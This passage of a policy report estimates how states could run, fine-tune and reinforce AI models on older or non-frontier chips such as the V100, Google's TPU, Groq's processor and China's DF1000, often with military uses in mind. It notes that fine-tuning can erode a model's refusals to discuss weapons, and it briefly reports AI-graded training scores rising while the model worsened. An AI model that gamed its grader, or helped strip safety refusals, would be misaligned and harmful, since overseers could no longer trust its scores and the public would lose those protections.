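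Memory capacity may be part of the reason for those failures. The model leaves only about 2 GB free on a 16 GB card, enough for the KV caches of a dozen short chats, so any further users would have to wait. Memory bandwidth doesn't explain the failures, because the V100 can read this model in 16 milliseconds and the T4 in 44.

Shi and colleagues also paired old cards with an A100. In the first arrangement, the A100 processes the prompt and the old card generates the reply. This suits the old card's strengths, but the A100 has to send it the whole KV cache. With the 7-billion-parameter model and a T4, that took more than 10 gigabits a second at only one prompt a second. In the second arrangement, the old card runs the small model for speculative decoding and the A100 verifies its output, which needs 65 to 434 times less network capacity.

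Choosing the best arrangement for each load cut carbon emissions by up to 40.6% compared with an A100 working alone, while still meeting the targets for over 90% of requests. Some of the saving comes from speculative decoding itself, which the lone A100 did not use. Still, a state with a few modern chips could get more out of them by using its old chips alongside them.

The models in those experiments are small and old by 2026 standards. Newer mixture-of-experts models suit the V100 better because the chip reads only a small share of their parameters for each token. In tests that Tom's Hardware covers, three 16 GB V100s ran Qwen 3.6 35B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. With 8-bit parameters and 4,000 tokens of earlier text, they generated 101 tokens a second for one user. The parts cost $1,042, not counting memory, storage, cooling, a case and the second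 main processor.

A dense 27-billion-parameter model ran at only 24 tokens a second on the same machine. If the cards work one at a time, as in a pipeline, their memory bandwidth would allow at most 33 tokens a second, so they reached about 73% of the limit. That supports the earlier estimate for the V100, which used a figure of 72% from a newer card.

The same article gives speeds for modern chips running the 35B model with a 128,000-token input. Two H100s generated about 315 tokens a second and one B200 about 455, compared with 73 for the three V100s. For a single user, the newer systems were about four and six times as fast, far less than the 210-fold gap in the DumpsterCluster tables. The comparison is rough because the newer chips ran the model at 16 bits and a company that rents them out sponsored the tests.

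Much larger models can also run at a comfortable speed. Nick Mermiges, a trial lawyer, built a server from eight 32 GB V100s so that his case files would never leave the office. The server runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, with most of its parameters compressed to 2 bits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer builds private AI server with eight used Nvidia V100 GPUs*, the model generates legal text at up to 118 tokens a second and code at up to 215. A small draft model predicts five tokens ahead, and code is faster because it is easier to predict. Mermiges took these measurements himself, and the server could at first handle only one request at a time.

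His layout uses two groups of four cards, like the one suggested for Mistral Large 4 in the last chapter. When he tried splitting every layer across all eight cards, the slow link between the groups greatly reduced the speed.

Mermiges later added four more cards, which gave him enough memory to hold all the model's experts at 4 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer’s $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* reports speeds of up to 184 tokens a second for code, even though the V100 has no 4-bit circuits. The machine was less robust than the DumpsterCluster, and shut down under four long chats at once when he let each card draw 200 watts.

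Running a new model on the V100 took specially written routines, which the last chapter described as a job for skilled programmers. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer upgrades eight-V100 private AI server* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the routines and ran the speed tests under Mermiges's direction. Such help makes old chips easier to use for anyone with access to a frontier model, though a state cut off from American AI services might have to rely on a weaker one.

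Owners of second-hand V100s will also soon lose Nvidia's driver support. The R580 driver series is the last to support these cards, and Tom's Hardware's *Reddit user pays $35 for a crypto mining rig* reports that security updates for the series end in October 2028.

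## Chips designed for inference at 14 and 28 nm

Nvidia designed the V100 for training and scientific simulation as well as inference, so it carries circuits that inference doesn't need. An inference-only chip can leave them out and use the silicon for whatever limits inference performance. Google has published a good test of how much this helps. In 2015, its data centres ran the same programs on two kinds of 28 nm chip, Nvidia's K80 and Google's own Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The TPU was about 15 times as fast as the K80, which is the card that used 20 times as much energy as the V100 in the hobbyist's test.

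### Google's 28 nm TPU

Google's TPU project began in 2013 with a forecast that the company would have to double the computing capacity of its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Its engineers designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months.

Most of the TPU's work happens in a grid of 65,536 small units. Each one multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the result to a running total 700 million times a second, which gives the chip a peak of 92 trillion operations a second. The units pass their results directly to their neighbours, so the chip rarely has to fetch from its larger on-chip memory. Using 8-bit integers also saves energy and silicon area, since multiplying them can take a sixth as much of each as 16-bit floating-point multiplication. The chip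 was rated at 75 watts and drew about 40 when busy.

Jouppi and colleagues tested six programs that represented 95% of Google's neural-network inference, including part of Google Translate and the Go-playing system AlphaGo. Google's developers wanted one of these programs to return 99% of its answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the K80 had to work in small batches and produced about 13,000 answers a second, while the TPU produced 225,000.

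The TPU was 15 times as fast as the K80 on average, but the results ranged from 60 times as fast on one program to no faster on another, a network for processing sequences. Google was also testing its own chip, against a K80 that ran below its top clock speed and used floating-point arithmetic. But both are 28 nm chips, so design accounts for nearly all of the difference.

The TPU's weakness was its memory bandwidth of only 34 GB/s, which limited four of the six programs. The slowest ran at 3% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate. Google's engineers calculated that a 50% faster clock would have made almost no difference, while using the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled the average speed.

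Slow memory also helps explain why the models were small, with 5 to 100 million parameters each. In 7 milliseconds, the TPU could read 238 MB, so a program with more than about 240 million 8-bit parameters would have missed the deadline before the chip had read them all once. (The cost of training larger models in 2015 was presumably another reason.)

Many military image detectors are still that small. The TPU reached 86 trillion operations a second on one image network and 14 trillion on another. At those rates, running the largest YOLOv8 detector on a thousand video feeds would take 90 to 550 TPUs. The chips would draw 4 to 22 kilowatts, not counting their servers.

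The TPU's memory would make it slow at generating text with a language model. Stored at 8 bits, Llama 3 8B would only just fit in the TPU's 8 GB of external memory, and reading the whole model for every token would limit the chip to four tokens a second. With the K80's type of memory, the limit would be about 23 tokens a second. A TPU with that memory could read the housing office's 700-token letter in about an eighth of a second at peak speed, not much slower than a V100. Nobody built this version, so its speeds are calculated, and designers would have to adapt it to compare each token with earlier ones, as language models do.

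They would also need to handle unusually large intermediate values. Patel and Singh explain that in models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few of these values are often about a hundred times larger than the rest, so simply rounding everything to 8 bits badly damages the output. One remedy, SmoothQuant, rescales the model so that the parameters absorb part of the range. Another is to keep the intermediate values at 16 bits, which halves the TPU's speed.

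### Groq's 14 nm processor

Jonathan Ross, who worked on the TPU, founded the chip company Groq in 2016. Its first processor avoids slow external memory by keeping all the parameters in SRAM, a fast memory made from the same transistors as the logic. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (Sharma, 2025) lists 230 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 TB/s, 188 TFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic, and a rated power of 215 watts. The memory bandwidth is nearly 90 times the V100's, even though the chip is made on a slightly older node.

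Sharma names TSMC as the manufacturer, but Groq itself has named GlobalFoundries. The difference matters because GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7 nm process in 2018, so a firm with no advanced node could make one of the fastest inference chips of its time.

The chip's balance point is only 2.4 FLOP per byte, compared with 139 for the V100. Generating text for one user with a model stored at 8 bits takes 2 FLOP per byte, so the chip's arithmetic units are fairly busy even when it serves one person at a time.

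The drawback is each chip's small memory. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter fills 305 chips, with a combined rated power of about 66 kilowatts. Two H100s could hold the same model with memory left over. The KV cache also needs memory. By Patel and Singh's figures, a single 4,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B takes up 1.3 GB, or six more chips, and a 128,000-token conversation would take nearly 190. The 4-bit file of Mistral Large 4 would need more than 2,600 chips.

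In return, the model runs fast. Each chip can read its whole memory in 2.9 microseconds, so even reading one at a time, all 305 would get through the model in less than a millisecond. That would allow about 1,100 tokens a second for one user. In April 2024 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, measured 284 tokens a second from Groq's service with Llama 3 70B. Passing data between hundreds of chips probably accounts for much of the shortfall, which would be consistent with Erdil's analysis.

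Speculative decoding increased speed much more than I/O tuning could have. In November 2024, Groq announced that the technique had raised its speed with Llama 3.1 70B from about 250 to 1,660 tokens a second on the same 14 nm chips. At that rate, the cyber agent's 100,000 tokens would take a minute, compared with about 27 minutes on eight V100s without speculative decoding.

The process node still matters for this design. SRAM is made on the same factory line as the logic, so an older node means less memory per chip. Graphcore's 7 nm processor, which also keeps its working memory on the die, has 900 MB in Sharma's table, about four times as much as Groq's. Groq's chip also can't use memory from a newer factory than its own, as a V100 can.

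In 2023 Groq chose Samsung's 4 nm process for its next chip. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross and other senior staff. (HotHardware describes the deal as a purchase of the technology, but Groq announced it as a non-exclusive licence.) Nvidia presented a successor chip, the Groq 3, in March 2026, to work alongside its graphics processors. It has about 500 MB of on-chip memory, so holding 70 GB of parameters would still take about 140 chips.

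### Wei Shaojun's proposal to stack memory on logic

Placing ordinary memory directly on top of the processor can give a chip more memory than Groq's without depending on HBM. Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, proposed this in a November 2025 speech. In Geopolitechs' translation, *Top Chinese chip expert:domestic 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM processes*, he claims that 14 nm logic joined to 18 nm memory could perform comparably to Nvidia's 4 nm chips. He said the approach could use 85% less energy than "conventional solutions" and cost 57% as much. He gave no test data in the speech and didn't identify the system he was comparing it with.

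The method uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two pieces of silicon directly, without solder. TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM* gives the spacing between connections as less than 10 micrometres. At 10 micrometres, one square millimetre fits 10,000 connections, about ten times the number of data connections in an HBM2 stack. As with HBM, the speed comes from using many connections in parallel. The wires are also very short, so moving data takes less energy.

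Wei's bandwidth claim has a sound physical basis, but his claims about computing performance are harder to assess. TrendForce relays a Chinese report that he put the design at 120 TFLOP/s and 2 TFLOP/s per watt, and said these figures beat Nvidia's A100. The A100's official peak is 312 TFLOP/s, so he can't be right about total speed, though his efficiency claim could be true, since the A100 delivers less than 1 TFLOP/s per watt.

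Even so, 2 TFLOP/s per watt would be almost five times the rated efficiency of the V100, which is made on a similar node, and 40% better than the H100's. Stacking saves energy on memory reads but does little to reduce the energy used for arithmetic. A compact number format could explain much of the gap, as it did for the TPU, but TrendForce doesn't say which format Wei meant.

### The DF1000

Eight months later, on 13 July 2026, Dongfang Suanxin, the Shanghai company that Wei chairs and runs, launched a 14 nm chip called the DF1000. According to etnet's *東方算芯發布全球首顆軟件定義近存計算3D芯片* (2026), the company was founded in May 2024 and has more than 500 staff.

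TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) gives the DF1000's claimed specifications: 520 TFLOP/s in bfloat16, 6.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and 900 GB/s for links to other chips. On paper, that is about half the H100's arithmetic speed and nearly twice its memory bandwidth. The claimed arithmetic speed is more than four times the 120 TFLOP/s that Wei claimed in November. One guess is that the DF1000 combines several dies of that earlier speed. If it also achieved Wei's figure of 2 TFLOP/s per watt, it would draw 260 watts.

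The company's own speed figures are hard to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (2026) reports 500 tokens a second on Llama 3 70B but omits the number of chips, the number of users and the bits per parameter. *Küresel ambargolara yerli mimariyle yanıt*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, attributes the figure to the company's laboratory.

Whether this is impressive depends on the missing details. At 8 bits per parameter, one DF1000 could read the model at most 91 times a second, so without speculative decoding it could not give a single user 500 tokens a second. Eight chips working together could read it about 730 times a second, but with the communication delays that Erdil assumes, they would reach only about 190 tokens a second. If 500 is the total for several users, one chip could reach it by serving six at once, provided the model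 fitted in its memory. That would be an ordinary result, somewhat below what Cao and colleagues measured per H100 on real conversations.

ChinaTechNews also reports 20 milliseconds per token for the much larger DeepSeek-3.2. That is 50 tokens a second for each user, comfortably fast enough for chat, but the article again omits the number of chips used.

TrendForce's account of the launch gives no independent test results, memory capacity, power consumption or yield. The hardware was on display at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference that month, so the company has shown that it can make at least some of these chips, but all the claims about their speed are still its own.

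Reports also differ on when the company can deliver the chips. TrendForce, citing the South China Morning Post, says that the DF1000 was ready for mass production and that the company expected shipments by the end of 2026. Four days after the launch, staff at the conference told reporters that mass-produced chips were already going to customers, according to Eastmoney's *东方算芯展出DF1000* (2026). United Daily News's *陸自研大模型訓練AI晶片* (2026) reported that Wei had said on 7 July that deployment would begin in the second half of the year with companies and universities in Shanghai. Small early deliveries followed by larger ones would fit all three accounts, but none gives a number of chips.

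United Daily News quotes Wei as saying that the DF1000 would be used mainly for training and for cloud services, and the company plans systems of up to 512 cards. City News Service's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* is unclear about which of the company's chips are for training. It says that the next generation is, then quotes Wei as saying that the current chips "focus on the training level". A chip with the DF1000's specifications could handle both training and inference, and high memory bandwidth suits inference especially well.

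ChinaTechNews lists two successors on the company's roadmap: the DF2000, also at 14 nm, with 1,000 TFLOP/s and 15 TB/s, and the DF3000, with twice the arithmetic speed and 20 TB/s. TrendForce reports that the DF2000 will launch in the fourth quarter of 2026, but Wei told City News Service that the next generation's design would only be finished by the end of the year. Chips usually come back from the factory months after their design is finished.

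### Capacity, bonding and memory supply

The table compares these designs with the V100 and H100. The last column is memory bandwidth divided by memory capacity. This equals the maximum number of tokens per second that one user could get from a dense model that fills the chip's memory.

| Chip | Node | Peak arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Memory | Rated power | Full reads of memory per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
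| TPU v1 | 28 nm | 92 TOPS (8-bit integer) | 34 GB/s | 8 GB | 75 W | 4 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 125 TFLOP/s | 900 GB/s | 16 GB | 300 W | 56 |
| H100 | 4 nm class | 989 TFLOP/s | 3,350 GB/s | 80 GB | 700 W | 42 |
| Groq | 14 nm | 188 TFLOP/s | 80,000 GB/s | 0.23 GB | 215 W | 348,000 |
| DF1000 (claimed) | 14 nm | 520 TFLOP/s | 6,400 GB/s | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |

(TOPS are trillions of operations a second. The arithmetic figures for the other chips are for 16-bit floating point.)

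The DF1000's memory capacity is the most important missing number. It can be roughly estimated from the density of ordinary 18 nm memory, which stores about 0.2 gigabits per square millimetre. At that density, one layer covering a processor of 800 square millimetres, about the size of the V100, would hold at most 20 GB. A 70 GB model would then need four layers or four chips, and a trillion-parameter model would need dozens of chips. Several dies side by side would hold more but use more silicon.

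A similar American design suggests that this limit is general. The start-up d-Matrix puts up to four layers of memory beneath the processor in its Raptor chip, and claims 20 times the bandwidth of HBM for the same area. HotHardware notes that the memory is much less dense than HBM. Long documents make the limit worse. *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (ServeTheHome, 2026) reports the company's estimate that 64 users with a million tokens each could need 935 GB for the KV cache alone.

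More memory layers would add capacity, but a fault in any layer or bond can ruin the chip. Suppose that 80% of logic dies and 80% of memory dies work, and that each bond succeeds 90% of the time. If the factory bonds whole wafers without first removing the bad dies, 58% of chips with one memory layer will work, but only 21% of those with four. These yields are invented, and spare circuits can rescue some faulty dies. Wei himself acknowledges, according to TrendForce, that stacking often lowers yields and that the lack of advanced nodes remains the ultimate ceiling on performance.

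Simpler chips may be easier to mass-produce. Guangyu Xinchen, another Shanghai company, says its 3D-stacked processor for devices outside data centres has entered mass-production deployment (Hsiao, 2026, *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment*).

These designs avoid the HBM shortage but still need a fairly modern memory factory. Dongfang Suanxin says that its whole supply chain is Chinese, though TrendForce's report doesn't name the memory maker. The 18 nm memory in Wei's proposal is at the threshold for American controls on equipment for making DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory. China already has factories that can make 18 nm memory. A state with 14 nm logic and no such factory would have to use whatever graphics or phone memory it could buy.

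## Fine-tuning existing models on older chips

A state that downloads a model will usually want to adapt it to its own documents, languages and tasks. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pre-training but far less text, so eight V100s are fast enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model in a few days. But they are short of memory, and the fine-tuning methods that need less hardware mostly work by storing less.

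### What training computes and stores

For each token of training text, the chip does three calculations per parameter. One produces the model's prediction, one carries the error back to the previous layer, and one works out how the parameter should change. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, counts each as one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. This is where the rule of thumb in the first chapter comes from:

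> training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

ChatBIT's developers had 100,000 military dialogues. If each had 1,000 tokens (a guess), the total would be 100 million. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on them once would take 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 39 hours on eight V100s at 30% of peak.

The 30% figure is an assumption. Cao and colleagues' V100s reached about 22% of peak in inference when processing long inputs with the 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the fine-tuning job would take 52 hours.

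Memory is a bigger problem. Full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, usually relies on an optimizer called AdamW. It decides how far to move each parameter using two running averages of past corrections. In the usual arrangement, each parameter needs 2 bytes for its own value, 2 for the current correction, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the two averages:

> memory for full fine-tuning ≈ 16 bytes × parameters

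Full fine-tuning takes about 16 GB per billion parameters, the entire memory of a 16 GB V100, before counting working memory. The 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.1 TB, or 70 V100s, but eight V100s have only 128 GB. Memory also limits the housing office's half-hour job, because full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model would fill all eight cards, even though one card could do the arithmetic.

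### LoRA and QLoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. It replaces each matrix W in the model with

> W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is called the rank. The addition has r × (m + n) parameters, compared with m × n in the original.

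An 8,192-by-8,192 matrix in Llama 3 70B has 67 million parameters, while B and A together have about 1 million at rank 64. Adding such a pair to every large matrix in the model's layers gives an adapter of about 830 million parameters, or 1.2% of the model. Training keeps corrections and running averages only for the adapter, which takes up about 13 GB at 16 bytes per parameter.

The chips still have to hold the original model, which is 140 GB at 16 bits. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, dealt with this by storing the fixed parameters at 4 bits, which cuts 140 GB to about 35. As in 4-bit inference, the chip unpacks the parameters to 16 bits before use. It then passes the error back through them to the adapter, which stays at 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues put the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama at under 48 GB, compared with more than 780 GB for full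 fine-tuning. (Their 780 GB is 12 bytes per parameter, which would fit an arrangement without the extra precise copy.)

Training also has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass. In one of the paper's examples, these results took 567 MB for a 7-billion-parameter model, while the adapter took only 26 MB. Gradient checkpointing cut the 567 MB to an average of 18 MB by discarding most of the results and recalculating them later.

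LoRA skips most of the third calculation for each parameter, so it needs only slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. That would cut the 70-billion-parameter example from 39 hours to about 26, but checkpointing repeats the first calculation, which brings the total back to about 39.

*FinLoRA* (2024), a project on financial language models, reports how much memory LoRA fine-tuning takes at rank 8. Llama 3 8B needed 31 GB with 16-bit parameters and 8.3 GB with 4-bit parameters. The housing office could fine-tune the 4-bit version on one 16 GB V100 in about two hours, at 30% of the chip's peak speed. Llama 3 70B needed about 43 GB at 4 bits. Its adapter had only 22 million parameters, which suggests it covered three matrices per layer. A rank-64 adapter on every matrix would raise the total to around 56 GB. Four of these V100s might just hold that, and eight would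 have plenty of room for longer texts.

The V100 must run QLoRA's 16-bit steps in FP16 because it lacks the bfloat16 format that Dettmers and colleagues used. Very small corrections can round to zero in FP16, so programmers scale them up before the backward pass and down again afterwards, which was standard practice when the V100 was new.

### What full fine-tuning gains for its extra memory

In most recent tests, LoRA performs only slightly worse than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells fine-tuning services, found that Llama and Qwen models learned equally well with either method from small and medium-sized datasets, as long as the LoRA adapter covered all the layers. Putting the adapter only on the parts that compare tokens with one another, as many early users did, gave worse results even with the same number of trained parameters.

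In a larger comparison, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four commercial tasks, with 5,000 examples each, about the size of the housing office's archive. They measured how well each model predicted unseen text. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The gap was smallest for the largest models. When an AI judge graded the two 8-billion-parameter models on the tasks, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning. This was not an independent test, because the judge applied the same criteria the researchers had used to build the training data.

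Other results favour full fine-tuning a little more. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 runs per method. In its main test, full fine-tuning was right 84.6% of the time and LoRA 82.6%. Some of that gap may come from a poorly chosen learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each correction. Changing it raised LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points, but full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites earlier evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate. A state with few experienced engineers might therefore get worse results from LoRA than these papers did.

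*Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) adapted the largest Whisper speech model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to Swiss German, a task closer to an intelligence service's needs. LoRA cut the share of wrong words from 28.6% to 26.3%, and full fine-tuning cut it to 25.6%. The full run also used twice as much audio, so the method may not explain the difference. The runs took about 56 and 73 hours on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine whose memory is less than a third as fast as a V100's. Full fine-tuning of this model needs about 25 GB, so two 16 GB V100s could probably do it.

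If a state wants to fine-tune all 70 billion parameters, a cluster like the DumpsterCluster has enough memory. Its 128 V100s hold 2 TB in total, and at 30% of peak they would process 100 million tokens in two and a half hours, or a little over three with activation checkpointing. Breakdowns matter less than in pre-training, because a three-hour run would usually finish without one if incidents happen every six days. The optimizer's running averages and the precise copies of the weights could also be kept in ordinary server memory, which would reduce the number of chips needed. Cao and colleagues' servers have 256 GB each, so four of them, with 32 V100s, might be enough, though each update would be slower.

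Mixture-of-experts models are much harder to fine-tune on old chips because all their parameters take up memory, while the arithmetic depends only on the parameters used for each token. One pass through 100 million tokens with Mistral Large 4 would take about three-quarters of the arithmetic that the 70-billion-parameter model needs, but full fine-tuning would take 16.8 TB of memory, or 1,050 V100s.

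LoRA helps less here too, since each expert needs its own adapter. When O'Neill and colleagues put rank-64 adapters on every expert of a 30-billion-parameter model, the adapters made up 8.4% of its size. At that proportion, adapters for Large 4 would need 1.4 TB during training. Thinking Machines Lab divides the rank by the number of experts used per token, which would cut the memory needed to about 350 GB. The adapters and the 4-bit model together would then fill about 60 V100s.

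### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Fine-tuning needs good examples, and one way to get them is distillation, in which a stronger model writes them. The chips store the same things as in other fine-tuning, but the datasets are often larger and the examples longer.

DeepSeek describes such a dataset in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the R1 reasoning model. The dataset has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek used it to train R1 and several smaller models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama that a PLA laboratory probably had in mind.

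One pass through the dataset takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model. At 30% of peak throughput, this would take eight V100s 70 days and 128 V100s a little over four days. An 8-billion-parameter model would take eight V100s about eight days. Long examples also strain memory. The coding examples average about 7,400 tokens. Even with checkpointing, training the 70-billion-parameter model on an example of that length requires storing nearly 10 GB of layer outputs across the cards.

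A developer also has to generate the training examples. Cao and colleagues' V100s each generated about 20 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 128 of them would need 19 days to generate 4.3 billion tokens, over four times as long as one training pass. A dataset like DeepSeek's would take longer, because DeepSeek generated several answers to many questions and kept only the correct ones. Creating it took 5,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. A developer can skip this step by using answers from somebody else's model. This way of acquiring capability belongs in the same category as copying or stealing a model.

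### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples. It attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training step makes successful attempts more likely. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers, and less well in military staff planning, where it rarely can.

Using another AI model as the marker can produce misleading scores. DeepSeek found that when one scored helpfulness, the scores could keep rising while the model being trained got worse at programming.

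Reinforcement learning suits old chips badly because much of the work is decode, in which the model generates text one token at a time. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that only this generation is sequential, and that the system can check and train on a finished attempt all at once. Longer attempts increase the share of time spent on generation. In a test by *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), each step took 134 seconds to generate text and 31 seconds to train on it. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, measured generation at 49% to 58% of the time in its own runs and cites figures above 90% for long outputs.

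In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, five times as many as all the project's other training combined. For the larger of its two models, generation took 87% of each step. The average attempt was about 3,700 tokens long, but a few ran to the 16,384-token limit, and the rest of the system spent most of its time waiting for them.

Adding more chips does little to shorten that wait. By the simplified calculation in the chapter on memory, eight V100s generate 61 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, so an attempt of 16,384 tokens takes four and a half minutes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1 made by reinforcement learning alone, in 10,400 steps. If every step had to wait for one such attempt, a run of that length would take at least 32 days on V100s, however many the operator had, and about 14 days on H100s. Operators can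 shorten the run by starting the next step before the slowest attempts finish.

Memory capacity is also a limit. Each R1-Zero training step used 512 attempts. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 3,700 tokens per attempt, the KV caches alone would take more than 600 GB, the memory of about 39 V100s. A smaller cluster would have to generate the attempts in several rounds. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth as the main constraint on generating attempts, as in ordinary inference.

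Speculative decoding helps here too. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts* found that it made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast with no visible loss of accuracy. Whole training steps were only 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast, because speculative decoding doesn't speed up the other stages.

LoRA removes much of the remaining memory problem. Thinking Machines Lab found that it matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, the smallest possible. The lab argues that rank 1 is enough because each attempt gives the model only about one bit of information, namely whether the answer was right. R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million attempts, and even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, which could store about 6 million bits. The lab therefore predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero, but it has not tested this. If the prediction is right, a cluster that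 can run a model has nearly enough memory to train it with LoRA.

DeepSeek's own run was large, but cheap by the standards of pre-training:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the example dataset | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total leaves out preliminary experiments, staff, and the pre-training of the base model, V3. DeepSeek says V3's training took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, 19 times as much.

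Estimates of the equivalent time on V100s vary widely. The H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, nearly eight times the V100's. In Cao and colleagues' tests where a 70-billion-parameter model generated a lot of text, the H100 was 24 to 65 times as fast as the V100. By those ratios, 10,000 V100s would need five to 40 days for the whole job. That is within reach of a large state, provided its engineers could make the software work at that scale. The 128-card cluster would need one to eight years, and it couldn't hold the model for full fine-tuning anyway.

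Smaller reasoning models cost much less to train. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives 3,800 A100-hours and about $4,500 for DeepScaleR, and 96 hours on an Nvidia A40 for Open-RS3. The A40 is a useful comparison for the V100 because its peak arithmetic is only about a fifth faster and its memory is slower. But the A40 has 48 GB of memory, so the same run would probably need several V100s. Both projects started from models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, so these figures leave out the training that produced most of their reasoning ability.

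### What fine-tuning adds and what it seldom adds

Fine-tuning is good at teaching a model a format or a narrow task, often with a small dataset. Dettmers and colleagues found that 9,000 well-chosen conversations made a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from a general collection. Their best model trained for 24 hours on one GPU and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a chatbot test judged by GPT-4. But they concluded that such tests weren't trustworthy, and GPT-4 still ranked far above their model.

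Fine-tuning can also add some knowledge of a field, as the Swiss German results show. Repeating the same documents is a poor way to add more. O'Neill and colleagues found that their models got worse at predicting new text after about two passes through the same data, while fresh examples kept helping. Tripling the number of examples cut the prediction error by about 20% on one task and 8% on another.

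In the same experiments, training a model on one task lowered its scores on each of the other three by 0.05 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. One 8-billion-parameter model followed 73% of general instructions after two passes through its training data but 34% after eight. A military model trained heavily on artillery reports may therefore become worse at other tasks.

Further fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, since developers use fine-tuning to teach models to decline dangerous requests. Dettmers and colleagues list removing undesirable behaviours among fine-tuning's uses, and an army would consider a refusal to discuss weapons undesirable. O'Neill and colleagues did not measure refusals, but their results show that a few thousand examples can quickly erode a model's earlier training.

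Broad knowledge is much harder to add. R1 and the chat version of V3 have the same base model, so DeepSeek's test results give some idea of what extra training can change:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, share of human entrants beaten) | 58.7% | 96.3% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, in English) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
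| C-SimpleQA (obscure facts, in Chinese) | 68.0% | 63.7% |

Mathematics and programming improved enormously, but factual recall rose slightly in English and fell in Chinese.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new ability or brings out what the base model already has. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* takes the second view, and its subtitle describes the method as "sparse policy selection, not capability learning". R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test rose from about 55% to 90%, which is a large practical gain whichever view is right. But the method depends on the base model because, as Thinking Machines Lab points out, a model that never earns any reward learns nothing. A state that wants a much stronger model therefore has to start from a stronger base.

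### Where fine-tuning stops being cheap

To teach a model a new language or a whole field thoroughly, developers continue its pre-training on a very large body of text. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 300 billion more tokens takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, 3,000 times as much as in the ChatBIT-sized example. The table assumes that chips run at 30% of their peak speed, and its two rows for full fine-tuning leave out the extra arithmetic for checkpointing.

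| Job with a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Time on 8 V100s | Time on 128 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit LoRA | 100 million | 39 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 million | Does not fit | 2.4 hours |
| 4-bit LoRA on a dataset the size of R1's | 4.3 billion | 70 days | 4.4 days |
| Continued pre-training | 300 billion | Does not fit | 10 months |

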